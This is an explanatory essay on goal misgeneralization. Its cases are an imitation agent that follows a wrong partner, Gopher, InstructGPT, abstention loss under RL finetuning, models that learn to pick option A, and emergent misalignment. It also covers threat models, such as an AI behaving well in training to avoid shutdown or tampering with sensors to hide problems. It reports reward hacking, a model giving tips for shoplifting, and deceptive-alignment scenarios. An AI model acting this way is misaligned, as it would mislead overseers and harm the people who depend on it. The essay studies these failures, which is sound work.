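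The harm in these cases depended on whether the agent's extra steps destroyed something the intended goal needed. A chest is still there after the agent fetches a useless key, and apples can still be collected after it fetches a shield, but a forest can't regrow once every tree is gone. Neither conceptual nor behavioral distance would have predicted this difference. "Chop trees as fast as possible" is at least as close to the intended goal as "collect keys" is, since chopping earns the reward. The greedy agent would also have avoided most of the harm by acting differently in just one situation, when a single tree was left.

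The missing conditions fit the near-miss expectation, and ordinary changes to the training data supplied two of them. The agents learned when to stop collecting shields from longer episodes, and when to stop collecting keys from a minority of levels with many keys. But under the same expectation, a slightly wrong goal should also preserve most of the reward, and in Tree Gridworld it did not.

One way to test whether an agent learned to take a step only when it is useful is to make the step useless and see whether the agent still takes it. In Monster Gridworld, shields became useless once the monsters had gone, but the 25-step agents kept collecting them. Someone who expects gross divergence would predict this, and could say that these agents never learned to check whether the step was useful. On this view, the agent in the maze simply collected keys, and its behavior resembled chest opening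 only because the training mazes were full of chests. But the 25-step agents also collected apples, so at least part of what they pursued was still the intended goal.

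## Cultural transmission: following the partner into penalties

DeepMind researchers also found an agent that pursued another player, rather than a place or an object as in the cases so far. They had trained it to learn a route by watching a partner who knew the way. When a new partner led it the wrong way, it kept following and lost a point at almost every stop.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues introduced the agent in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Cultural transmission is the passing of knowledge from one individual to another. They wanted an agent that could learn a route on the spot from a person or a program, in a world it had never seen, and remember it after the demonstrator left.

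### Spheres in a hidden order

The agent steers a figure around a square, bumpy landscape with obstacles to jump over or walk around. The landscape contains several colored spheres, and the game picks a hidden cyclic order in which to visit them. The first sphere the agent enters always earns +1. After that, entering the next sphere in the order earns +1 and entering a wrong one earns −1. Following the order in reverse earns the same rewards. After a mistake, the wrong sphere becomes the new starting point, so the agent can again follow the order in either direction.

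With n spheres there are (n − 1)! cyclic orders, and two of them earn reward. An agent that chooses an order at random therefore has a 2/(n − 1)! chance of picking a rewarded one, which is 1 in 3 for four spheres, 1 in 12 for five and 1 in 60 for six.

Guessing one sphere at a time doesn't earn points on average either. With five spheres, two of the other four are right when the agent has just made a fresh start, so a random guess breaks even on average. But a correct move fixes the direction of travel, after which only one of the four is right and a random guess loses half a point on average. In the long run, an agent that chooses spheres at random loses about 0.2 points per visit. Agents that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

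### How training made copying pay

During training, the partner was a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent's reward came only from its own visits, so it earned nothing for staying near the bot. The researchers also fed the agent's most recent reward into its network, along with its view of the world.

To make the agent remember the route, the researchers gave the bot a small chance at every step of vanishing or, if it was already gone, reappearing. With their settings, this happened between 2 and 40 times on average in an episode of 1,800 steps. An agent that could only follow the bot would stop earning points whenever the bot vanished, so an agent could score more by memorizing the order.

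The researchers also added a second training signal, which they call an attention loss. The network had to predict the partner's position from its own memory, and the error in this prediction had ten times the weight of the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. Without this signal, agents ignored the partner bot and scored zero. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had reported a similar result in a flat grid version of the task, where only agents with an extra prediction task learned from experts.

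In a small, empty world with four spheres, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move around, then to follow the bot, and then to remember the route when the bot vanished. Finally, it learned to experiment by trying spheres and inferring the correct order from the rewards, and it then outscored the bot whether or not the bot was there.

Bhoopchand and colleagues deliberately kept their main agent from reaching the last phase, because they wanted to study imitation. They measured how much an agent relied on the bot by comparing its scores with the bot present throughout (A_full), with the bot present for the first half (A_half) and with no bot (A_solo), each as a share of the bot's own score E:

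CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

On this measure, an agent that only follows scores about 0.75, one that follows and remembers scores about 1, and one that does equally well with or without a partner scores about 0. During training, a program added larger and more cluttered worlds when the score rose above 0.85 and narrowed the range of worlds when it fell below 0.75. As a result, copying stayed more rewarding than working out the order alone.

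### A partner that is always wrong

Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with several kinds of partner that stayed for the whole episode. One was an anti-expert, a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The test worlds were 32 meters square, with obstacles and five spheres, and the researchers averaged results over 100 random seeds for each partner.

The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far below the 0 or 1 it would usually have got by standing still or moving at random. It steered around obstacles as skillfully as ever but went from one wrong sphere to the next, even though it could observe its rewards falling. For comparison, an expert bot averages 23.5 points in a flat world of the same size with five spheres.

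A hypothetical run of ten visits illustrates the reward shortfall. The agent earns 10 points if it follows an expert. If it follows the anti-expert, it earns 1 point for the first sphere and loses a total of 9 for the other nine. In the table, random play counts as 0.

| What the agent does | Score | Reward shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an expert for ten visits | +10 | 0 |
| Follows the anti-expert for five visits, works out the order, then visits five spheres correctly | +2 | 0.8 |
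| Stands still | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the anti-expert for ten visits | −8 | 1.8 |

As the number of visits grows, the shortfall in the last row approaches 2. The agent's skill made the result worse, because a clumsier agent that kept losing sight of its partner would have entered fewer wrong spheres and lost less reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, running past the coin was never worse than standing still.

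The second row is possible because a partner that is always wrong reveals the right order. Suppose that order is 1-2-3-4-5. Each wrong move joins two spheres that are not neighbors in that order, so an anti-expert that starts at sphere 1 and visits all five has to go 1-3-5-2-4 or the mirror image, 1-4-2-5-3. The four penalties then rule out every order except the right one and its reverse.

The intended behavior that Shah and colleagues describe requires less deduction. The agent would follow the anti-expert to the second sphere, notice the penalty, and start exploring for itself.

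### A proxy goal or misplaced trust

Copying was a sensible thing to learn. *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that when two agents are rewarded for the same things, imitating the expert is easier and safer than exploring at random. In training, the partner always knew the right order and never led the agent into penalties. If the agent was penalized while the partner was present, it must have strayed, and the best response was to follow more closely.

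The agent may therefore have had the correct goal all along, visiting the spheres in the right order, but wrongly believed that its partner knew the order. Similarly, the woodcutting agent may not have known that trees would stop growing back.

Bhoopchand and colleagues' plots of single episodes count against this reading. In one, the bot showed the right order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent followed it. In another, the bot vanished after showing the right order, and the agent continued correctly from memory. The agent could evidently remember a correct route, and in the first episode it had just been earning points on one, so it needed only to continue that route without the bot.

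In a third episode, the bot showed a wrong route and then vanished, and the agent kept repeating that route by itself. Each plot covers only one episode, so the plots show that the agent can behave this way, but not how often it does.

Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a hint inside the network, a unit in the agent's memory whose activity jumps whenever the agent enters a sphere. When the agent was alone, the jump was smaller if the sphere brought a penalty, but with the expert present, penalties did not reduce it. The researchers suggest that the unit anticipates reward. If so, the agent could detect a disappointing result but disregarded it when the expert was there. However, this evidence comes from one unit in a few episodes, and it fits a persistent belief that following the partner brings reward as well as it fits a goal of copying.

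Another objection is that the agent may not have known how to do anything else. It can't solve the task without a bot, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the system be capable of the intended goal. The agents that learned to experiment in the small world suggest that further training could supply the missing skill, but nobody has shown that a little tuning would be enough for this one in larger worlds. However, the agent could have avoided most of the loss without exploring if it had stopped entering spheres, as the agents trained alone did.

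*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) calls the proxy "follow the red agent", while the full paper calls it imitating the demonstration. Imitation is the better description, because the agent repeated the wrong route after the bot had gone. However, the agent didn't need to copy the expert's exact movements. When the researchers added random noise to those movements, the agent could still work out and remember the right route until the noise exceeded 30%, even though it had never encountered such noise in training.

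The goal "do what the partner does" can be stated without mentioning spheres, orders or points. Conceptually, it is about as far from the intended goal as "move right" is from "get the coin". The behavioral distance is close to zero beside an expert and 90% in the example of ten visits beside the anti-expert. Together with a shortfall well above 1, this fits the gross-divergence expectation. The alternative description, "visit the spheres in the right order, which the partner always knows", would be a near miss with one false assumption. It accounts equally well for the agent following its partner, but only if the agent keeps that assumption despite repeated penalties and a remembered correct route. The description then predicts almost the same behavior as a goal of copying.

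A partner that wandered past the spheres without touching them could help to distinguish an agent whose goal was only to copy its partner from one whose goal was to visit the spheres in the right order. The first would follow the partner, while the second would have a reason to go to the spheres anyway.

As with CoinRun, the proxy was understandable. The partner had always been right in training, and anyone who knew that could have guessed that the agent would follow a bad partner too. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the result unsurprising for that reason.

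### Was the feedback correct?

The extra training signal complicates the claim that the agent learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. The reward itself was correct, since every right visit earned a point and every wrong visit lost one. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent trained on a faulty reward would have scored high on it. This agent scored very poorly.

But the attention loss also shaped the network, by training it to keep track of its partner, and without that loss it never learned to follow. The loss measured the difference between the network's prediction of its partner's position and the true position, and an agent can know where its partner is and still walk the other way. The prediction error also didn't count toward the agent's reward, so the loss gave it no points for staying close.

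The attention loss is best seen as a deliberate inductive bias, like the six identical grids that marked the dish in the rebuilt cheese experiment.

The choice of training worlds probably matters more. The program that adjusted them used a measure that falls when an agent does well alone, and the researchers used it to stop the agent from learning to do without its partner. They never rewarded a wrong visit, but they made sure that copying remained the best way to earn rewards for correct ones. In their small world without this adjustment, the same kind of agent went on to learn the order by experiment. That agent might not have abandoned an anti-expert either, but it at least had another way to earn points.

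The case therefore still counts as goal misgeneralization, with the qualification that the designers worked hard to get an imitator, though not one that would imitate anybody.

Shah and colleagues describe the case as found "in the wild", because nobody built the agent to demonstrate the problem. Edward Hughes, who worked on the original agent, told them about it. That description applies to the failure and not to the copying, which was the purpose of the project, or to the anti-expert, which someone had to program. It still sets the case apart from CoinRun, where the researchers moved the coin in order to demonstrate the problem. (How much more a found case can say about other systems is a question for later.)

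### More varied partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed training the agent with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different aims. This might teach the agent selective social learning, which means deciding whom to copy, what to copy and when to explore alone. It was still only a proposal in the team's revised account, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). Shah and colleagues endorsed the idea, but they tested more varied training in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld, not with this agent.

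Imitation researchers had given the problem little attention. According to *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023), work on robots that learn by imitation usually assumes only one possible demonstrator. The grid version of the sphere task, however, included some imperfect experts in training. Agents that learned beside them did better than agents trained alone, but the agent surpassed its expert in only one of five runs.

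Cook, Lu and colleagues, again including Hughes, ran the closest later test in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024). In their simplest task, an agent had to find a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. During training it could watch an oracle that knew the sequence, but the researchers corrupted some of the oracle's information so that the oracle was sometimes wrong. They also showed the oracle less and less often over the course of each episode.

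Agents trained with an oracle that was too accurate did worse in later tests. Cook and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the oracle, which kept the agents from learning to work things out for themselves. If the oracle was too random, the agents never learned to use other agents' knowledge. With an intermediate amount of noise, successive generations of agents, each learning from the best of the previous one, eventually outperformed the oracles they had trained with.

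In a harder task, where agents had to find goals on a grid in the right order, the best training oracles were more accurate but still imperfect. These agents remained somewhat dependent on demonstrations, and their scores usually dipped in the last trial or two, when they had little or no help.

These results support the view that agents come to depend on near-perfect partners, and they suggest that exposure to fallible partners can reduce this dependence. They don't establish that such exposure would help an agent facing an anti-expert. An agent can do well by trusting an oracle with faulty information a little less, because the oracle is sometimes right, but it would still lose points if it made the same small adjustment with a partner that is wrong at every step.

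*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a simulated robot learns from four experts' judgments about which behavior is better. One expert always gave the reverse of the right judgment. The method learned a separate level of trust for each expert, positive for the three reliable ones and negative for the fourth, so it reversed that expert's judgments and learned from them. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for one trained on the true reward, while two of the three rival methods almost never succeeded. But this learner could compare four experts judging the same task. The agent among the spheres had only one partner at a time, and would have had to use its own penalties to discover that the partner was wrong.

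## Language models: a rule learned without its exceptions

The agent that followed its partner learned to do so over a long course of reinforcement learning, but a language model can learn an unintended rule from a page of text. Shah and colleagues showed this using simple arithmetic problems with Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

### "What's 6?"

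Developers train a language model to continue text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next word is. People can therefore give it a task by writing a prompt, a piece of text whose natural continuation is the right answer.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher a prompt that first described a computer system for evaluating expressions with "zero or more unknown variables". The system asks for the value of any unknown and gives the result once it has them all. Ten sample dialogues followed, each about an expression with two unknowns, such as −3 − f + q. In each one, the computer asked for the two values in turn and then answered. Gopher then had to take the computer's role for a new expression with zero to three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, the researchers generated 100 prompts and measured the probability that Gopher would continue with a question or an answer.

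Gopher asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns, which it had not seen in the examples. When there were none, it still asked. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the correct answer, 8. Given 9 − 8, it asked for the value of 8. (It also made some plain arithmetic mistakes. Told that u was −4, it evaluated 6 + u as −4. Those are capability failures and have nothing to do with the needless questions.)

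The ten dialogues in the prompt played the role of training data, although none of Gopher's parameters changed during the experiment. They favored some of the many rules the network could follow over others. Google DeepMind (2022) describes this as few-shot learning. All ten dialogues were correct, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require a reward.

If n is the number of unknowns, Gopher should have asked n questions, but in the published dialogues it asked max(1, n). Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. One could object that "goal" is too grand a word for completing a pattern. Gopher was trained to predict text, and it did this well, since if all ten dialogues begin with a question, the eleventh probably will too. But simple copying would have produced two questions every time, and Gopher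 adjusted the number.

That is the intended rule without its exception for zero unknowns, which the opening of the prompt had mentioned. The behavioral distance is small with one to three unknowns and large with none. The reward shortfall depends on how much one minds the needless question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a needless question loses 0.1, and random guessing earns about nothing, the shortfall is 0.1.

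Gopher asked for values even when asking was no longer useful, much as the agent in the maze collected spare keys. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that also collected keys it didn't need. When a key opened a door on the way to its goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. It still picked up the key in 17% of runs where the key had no use, and in 67.3% of runs in a world with two paths, one of which held a useless key. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is a weaker case than Gopher's because the suspected source of the behavior is text the model had seen long before, rather than correct examples of the task.

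### Advice for a shoplifter

OpenAI made InstructGPT by further training its language model GPT-3 using people's judgments of its answers, with the aim of making it helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the original GPT-3 only produced more questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT replied with a long paragraph of tips, including bribing or threatening an employee.

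Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning included few harmful requests. On harmless questions, a model following the rule "give an informative answer" would reply the same way as one following "give an informative answer unless it would help someone do harm", so high ratings for good answers would not have taught the model the exception.

The paper lists this only as a possible example, because OpenAI had told its labelers, the people who rated the answers, to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. If the labelers would have preferred a polite refusal to the shoplifting tips, this is goal misgeneralization, but if they would have rated the tips highly, the model did what it was trained to do and the fault lay in the feedback.

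In a private exchange with Shah and colleagues, one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, with some labelers preferring the harmful answer and others not. If so, even the counterfactual may not settle whether the case fits the definition, because inconsistent feedback doesn't correctly measure either goal.

If this case counts as goal misgeneralization, the proxy is again the intended rule without one of its conditions. The behavioral distance is close to zero for ordinary questions and could be anything up to 100% for harmful ones, since a single published answer can't establish a rate. The shortfall could be severe. GPT-3's string of questions is a fair stand-in for a random policy, so if a refusal scores 1, irrelevant text 0 and usable criminal advice −1, InstructGPT's shortfall on this request is 2. The less capable model did less harm here,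 as a less capable agent would have when paired with the anti-expert.

### Trained always to have an answer

Developers of more recent models often add a round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. This kind of reward is among the most reliable available, but every problem in the training set has an answer, so the model gets no practice with unanswerable questions.

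In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. One set consisted of 600 word problems that people had checked and labeled as unanswerable. On these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" 30% of the time before the training and 8% of the time afterwards. The other three models also refused to answer less often on all three sets.

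In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, where only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by altering ordinary problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact. The table shows the results for the same Qwen model.

| Test | All training problems answerable | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, refused | 8% | 85% |
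| Unanswerable altered competition problems, refused | 2% | 90% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, refused | 9% | 99% |
| Grade-school word problems, correct | 90% | 85% |
| Harder mathematics problems, correct | 72% | 72% |

The unanswerable training problems were all mathematical, yet the model also learned to refuse factual questions. Unanswerable problems had little effect on any of the models when they made up 1% of the training data, and the smallest model needed 30%. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2% of the levels was enough to change most of the agent's behavior.

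The feedback was correct if the intended goal was only to say "I don't know" when a problem has no answer, since no such problem came up. But the instruction also applied to solvable problems that were too hard for the model. On those, an honest "I don't know" earned 0 and a lucky guess earned 1, so the reward favored guessing. The case is therefore the clearest example of goal misgeneralization when the intended goal is limited to unanswerable problems.

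This would be a capability failure if the models could no longer recognize an unanswerable question. The second version of the training doesn't rule that out, because its thousands of examples might have taught the skill from scratch. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) offers better evidence from the newer Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In one problem, the models had to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call that cost 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but they weren't given the rate for the first sixteen. They routinely wrote that the opening rate was missing, then assumed one and gave an exact price. Across the study's problems, the 4-billion-parameter model answered anyway in more than 40% of the cases where it had noted a missing fact.

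Li and Gu then trained this model on the payphone problem alone. They told a copy of the model to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't, then adjusted the original, which didn't get that instruction, to match the copy's next-word probabilities. After ten adjustments, the model abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions in subjects including history and graduate-level science, up from 47.0%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. The same training on a version of the problem with the missing rate restored brought no improvement.

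Ten adjustments on one problem is very little tuning, so by Shah and colleagues' test of capability, Qwen3 already had the skill and didn't use it. This doesn't prove that the models Shi and colleagues trained had the skill too, and nobody outside the company that made Qwen3 can check that all the feedback it received was correct. The two studies make a good case for goal misgeneralization only when taken together.

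The problem occurs in more than one family of models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, most of them from 2024, on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two models fine-tuned to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training, even in mathematics and science. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

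The goal "answer the question" differs from "answer the question if it has an answer" by one clause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's losses were much larger than Gopher's. On the 600 word problems, it acted differently from a system with the intended goal 92% of the time. Assuming a random policy would never say "I don't know", the model's reward shortfall on those problems was also 0.92. Training accounts for only part of this, because the model already failed to refuse 70% of the time before that training.

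### Always option A

Training a language model can also go wrong when two different rules earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes an experiment much like the CoinRun one. The researchers turned 1,266 grade-school word problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and always put the correct answer at A. Models from three families earned reward for choosing the correct option and for using the right format. Every example was correct, but "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same reward. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions.

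Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26% to 94%. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. This may be partly because a model that already gets nearly everything right has little to gain from a shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B was good at these problems too.

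The order of training probably encouraged the shortcut. In the first stage, the models had to give a letter with no reasoning, and in the second they gave the letter before the reasoning. They could work through the arithmetic first only in the third stage, when choosing A may already have been well established.

Although choosing A takes no skill, the models' written reasoning suggests that the training had not simply destroyed their ability to do arithmetic. On a problem that asked how much more one juice box cost than another, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model correctly worked out $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, but then chose A, which was 3. A strict check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, found this kind of mismatch in 19% of the model's test answers. Another language model, acting as a judge, found it in 66%. After the same training with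 shuffled answers, the figures were 0% and 6%. The two checks gave very different rates, but both indicate that this model could often still solve problems it got wrong. For Llama 3.1-8B, the rates were only 16% and 29%, so for many of its errors the written reasoning gives no sign that it could still do the arithmetic.

The model's habit of choosing A extended well beyond arithmetic. On 50 exam questions in subjects such as biology and logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training with shuffled answers. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. A further 200 steps of training on shuffled mathematics problems lowered the rate only from 84% to 70%.

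"Choose A" has nothing to do with mathematics and can be stated without mentioning the question, so conceptually it lies as far from the intended goal as "go to the corner" lies from "get the cheese". If the best policy gets every problem right and a random one gets a quarter right, Llama 3.1-8B's shortfall is (1 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.92. That happens to equal the figure for the model that answered unanswerable word problems, whose goal was off by a single clause. (The loss there fell only on questions without answers, whereas this one covers the whole test.)

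Swapping the two options shows that the model had learned to prefer one letter, though someone who saw only its answer to the career question might conclude that it had acquired murderous values. Like "go right" in CoinRun, this proxy was easy to foresee, because the researchers had built the experiment around it.

### When the feedback favors the bad behavior

A model can also learn a rule without its condition when the reward is faulty. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which grew from GPT-5.1 onwards. The reward used to train "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose, unintentionally favored answers that mentioned such creatures. That reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the personality wasn't in use. OpenAI then reused some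 of the resulting answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit.

Mentions of goblins still depended partly on the Nerdy personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so goblins were nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere. The case isn't goal misgeneralization, because nobody at OpenAI had wanted goblins even from the Nerdy personality, but the behavior spread from one setting to others in a similar way.

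Emergent misalignment seems to stray much further. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to coding requests that contained security flaws, and found that it then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and found that training on bad advice in other fields also caused it. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions such as robbing a bank. A reader could take this as the best evidence for gross divergence, since "write insecure code" and "be evil" are very different descriptions.

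Emergent misalignment doesn't meet the definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback, because the training favored bad behavior. In Wang and colleagues' controls, models trained on correct code and correct advice did not become misaligned. When the researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers produced misalignment, and one that rewarded accurate answers did not. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fairly lists the effect beside goal misgeneralization as another form of unintended generalization.

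The learned goal may also be closer to the training data than it seems. Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for internal features that became more active after the bad training. The feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They propose that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that playing a malicious one makes insecure code more likely. If so, "write insecure code" and "act like a malicious character" both fit the fine-tuning data, and the learned goal looks distant only to someone who had the first description in mind.

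Researchers have not settled how much it matters whether the training data looks malicious. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found no misalignment when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did find some. In that study, no answers were misaligned before training, compared with 2% to 5% after training on insecure code and 4% to 7% after training on the educational version. The margins of error are wide enough that the two rates may not differ.

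The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well and left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

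## What small experiments can show about more capable systems

Most of the agents in the documented cases could do little more than cross a maze or a video-game level. The people who worry most about goal misgeneralization are thinking of systems that could run a company or do scientific research with little supervision. The small cases are still among the best evidence available, but the way researchers produced them affects which distances between proxy and intended goals they could reveal.

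### What the experiments could not have found

Training would have removed a goal that earned too little reward, so the behavioral distance in training was bound to be small in every documented case. Conceptual distance is less restricted, because a proxy has to correlate with reward but need not resemble the intended goal. This is how "move right" could stand in for "get the coin".

A system that understood its own training could have almost any goal and still earn full reward. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical AI systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. One does its task as intended, while the other has some undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically in training, so even correct feedback can't determine which one training produces.

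If the robot arm at the postal depot wanted to live by the sea, and knew that its owners send their most reliable arms to a depot on the coast, it would place every parcel correctly in order to be sent there, though its goal has nothing to do with parcels. None of the game-playing agents could have done this, because none knew it was in training. The experiments therefore don't cover this way of ending up with a very distant goal, and may make proxies look conceptually closer to the intended goals than they would be in more capable systems.

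Small environments also offer few goals to learn. A CoinRun level contains some hazards, a coin, a wall and a direction to run in, so even the strangest goal an agent could learn there would involve things like these. CoinRun is therefore a poor test of whether training tends to produce bizarre goals.

A simple coin-collecting game is also unlikely to reveal small errors in an agent's goal. An agent that had learned to chase anything round and yellow would have a slightly wrong goal, but it would still go for the coin in every test level, and its designers would count it as a success. A goal such as honesty has many more parts that a system could get slightly wrong. Kokotajlo lists some questions that an instruction to be honest leaves open, such as whether a system may lie to prevent imminent harm or say something true but misleading.

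The games also limit how far an agent's reward can fall short. CoinRun has no negative rewards, so an agent can't score below zero, but an AI system with access to bank accounts would have no such lower limit on how badly it could do.

Most of the experiments were also designed with a particular failure in mind. Many of Shah and colleagues' examples were "deliberately designed to display goal misgeneralization", and they conclude that such examples reveal little about how likely the problem is. Researchers who put every coin at the right-hand end in training have more or less chosen the proxy, so proxies look more predictable in these experiments than when they arise by accident. The choice of test also increases the behavioral distance.

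The agent that followed its partner into penalties is the main exception, because nobody trained it to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. It shows that an agent can learn a proxy goal in an ordinary research project, but not how often this happens, since nobody has counted the trained agents that learned the intended goal.

Shah and colleagues suggest a more systematic study, which would vary many features that stay fixed in training, count how many lead to misgeneralization, and repeat the count with larger models. Brown and Young came closest to this when they tested maze agents on hundreds of pairs of objects. The agents' goals mostly shared a color or shape with the object they had trained on. This is mild evidence that misgeneralized goals stay close to the intended one when researchers haven't chosen the test to separate two particular goals.

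### Whether small differences matter

Grace's case for near misses starts from differences between people. Two people who reflected indefinitely would probably still disagree about some values, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values are therefore a region rather than a single point. A larger region around it contains values that incentives can keep in check, much as particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest. How close an AI system's values need to be to human values is then a question of degree, and Grace points out that nobody knows the answer.

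Grace also disputes that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving one component out of a description of them could ruin the result. Without boredom, for example, the best possible future might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose would look wrong too, yet networks that generate pictures of faces don't leave out noses. Grace gives eight such pictures, not handpicked, as examples, but did once see a generated face made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but a network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, and Grace expects them to shrink with more data.

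The documented cases qualify that last expectation. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels helped, but adding more levels of the same kind probably would not have. Similarly, a network that learned to draw faces only from pictures of people in red hats might draw noses very well but never draw a bare head.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small differences are harmless. Write U(s) for the true value of an outcome s, and U′(s) for the score an AI system gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s* is the truly best outcome and s′ is the one the system scores highest, then

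U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

If the system's scores are never off by more than ε, it loses at most 2ε by following them. For example, if true values run from 0 to 100 and the scores are never off by more than one point, the loss is at most two points.

Jenner and Treutlein worry about scores that are nearly perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. Suppose a score is correct for 999,999 outcomes but gives 1,000 points to one worthless outcome. Its average error is only a thousandth of a point, but a system that maximizes the score will choose the worthless outcome.

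Grace asked for a concrete example of a slight difference in values that would be a disaster. Jenner and Treutlein offer an AI system that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything appears fine. This differs from an ordinary disagreement between humans because people with quite different values would all object if they knew. The tampering would be goal misgeneralization only if the training feedback had been correct but had never covered tampering. If the people giving feedback would have approved of the false readings, the feedback itself was flawed, and Jenner and Treutlein think that is the bigger problem.

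They also doubt the comparison with faces. A network that draws ordinary faces only has to imitate examples, but nobody has examples of superhuman performance to imitate. The obvious alternative is to search for the output that a second network scores highest, but the image that a face-recognizing network scores as most facelike isn't a face.

One can answer that good image generators don't search for the most facelike image, and that developers could avoid building AI systems that search in this way. Grace similarly suggests that many useful systems might behave like someone who tries to make Walmart profitable without inventing nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains. Jenner and Treutlein accept this for tasks like driving a car. But a system that succeeds at a task humanity as a whole can't currently do must find new ways of doing it, and they expect most of these to include steps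 such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

The documented errors look more like the kind that Jenner and Treutlein describe. Most of the agents did very well where the intended and proxy goals agreed and often failed completely where they conflicted, rather than pursuing the intended goal slightly badly everywhere. However, the agents mostly didn't seek out such conflicts. The coin, for example, was in a new place because a researcher had moved it, not because the agent preferred levels of that kind.

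### A wrong concept or a balance of drives

Nate Soares (2023), in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, separates two failures that people often call by the same name. In both, an AI system learns to cheer people up, at first with jokes, flowers and sympathy. In one, the system does pursue happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from the human one in extreme cases. Once it can bring those cases about, it locks everybody up under guard and keeps them on opiates.

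In the other failure, the system has several unrelated drives, perhaps for energy and memory, but none for happiness. Together, these drives happen to produce kind behavior under training conditions. When the system becomes more capable or its surroundings change, the drives no longer balance, and it spends most of its resources on things that don't benefit people.

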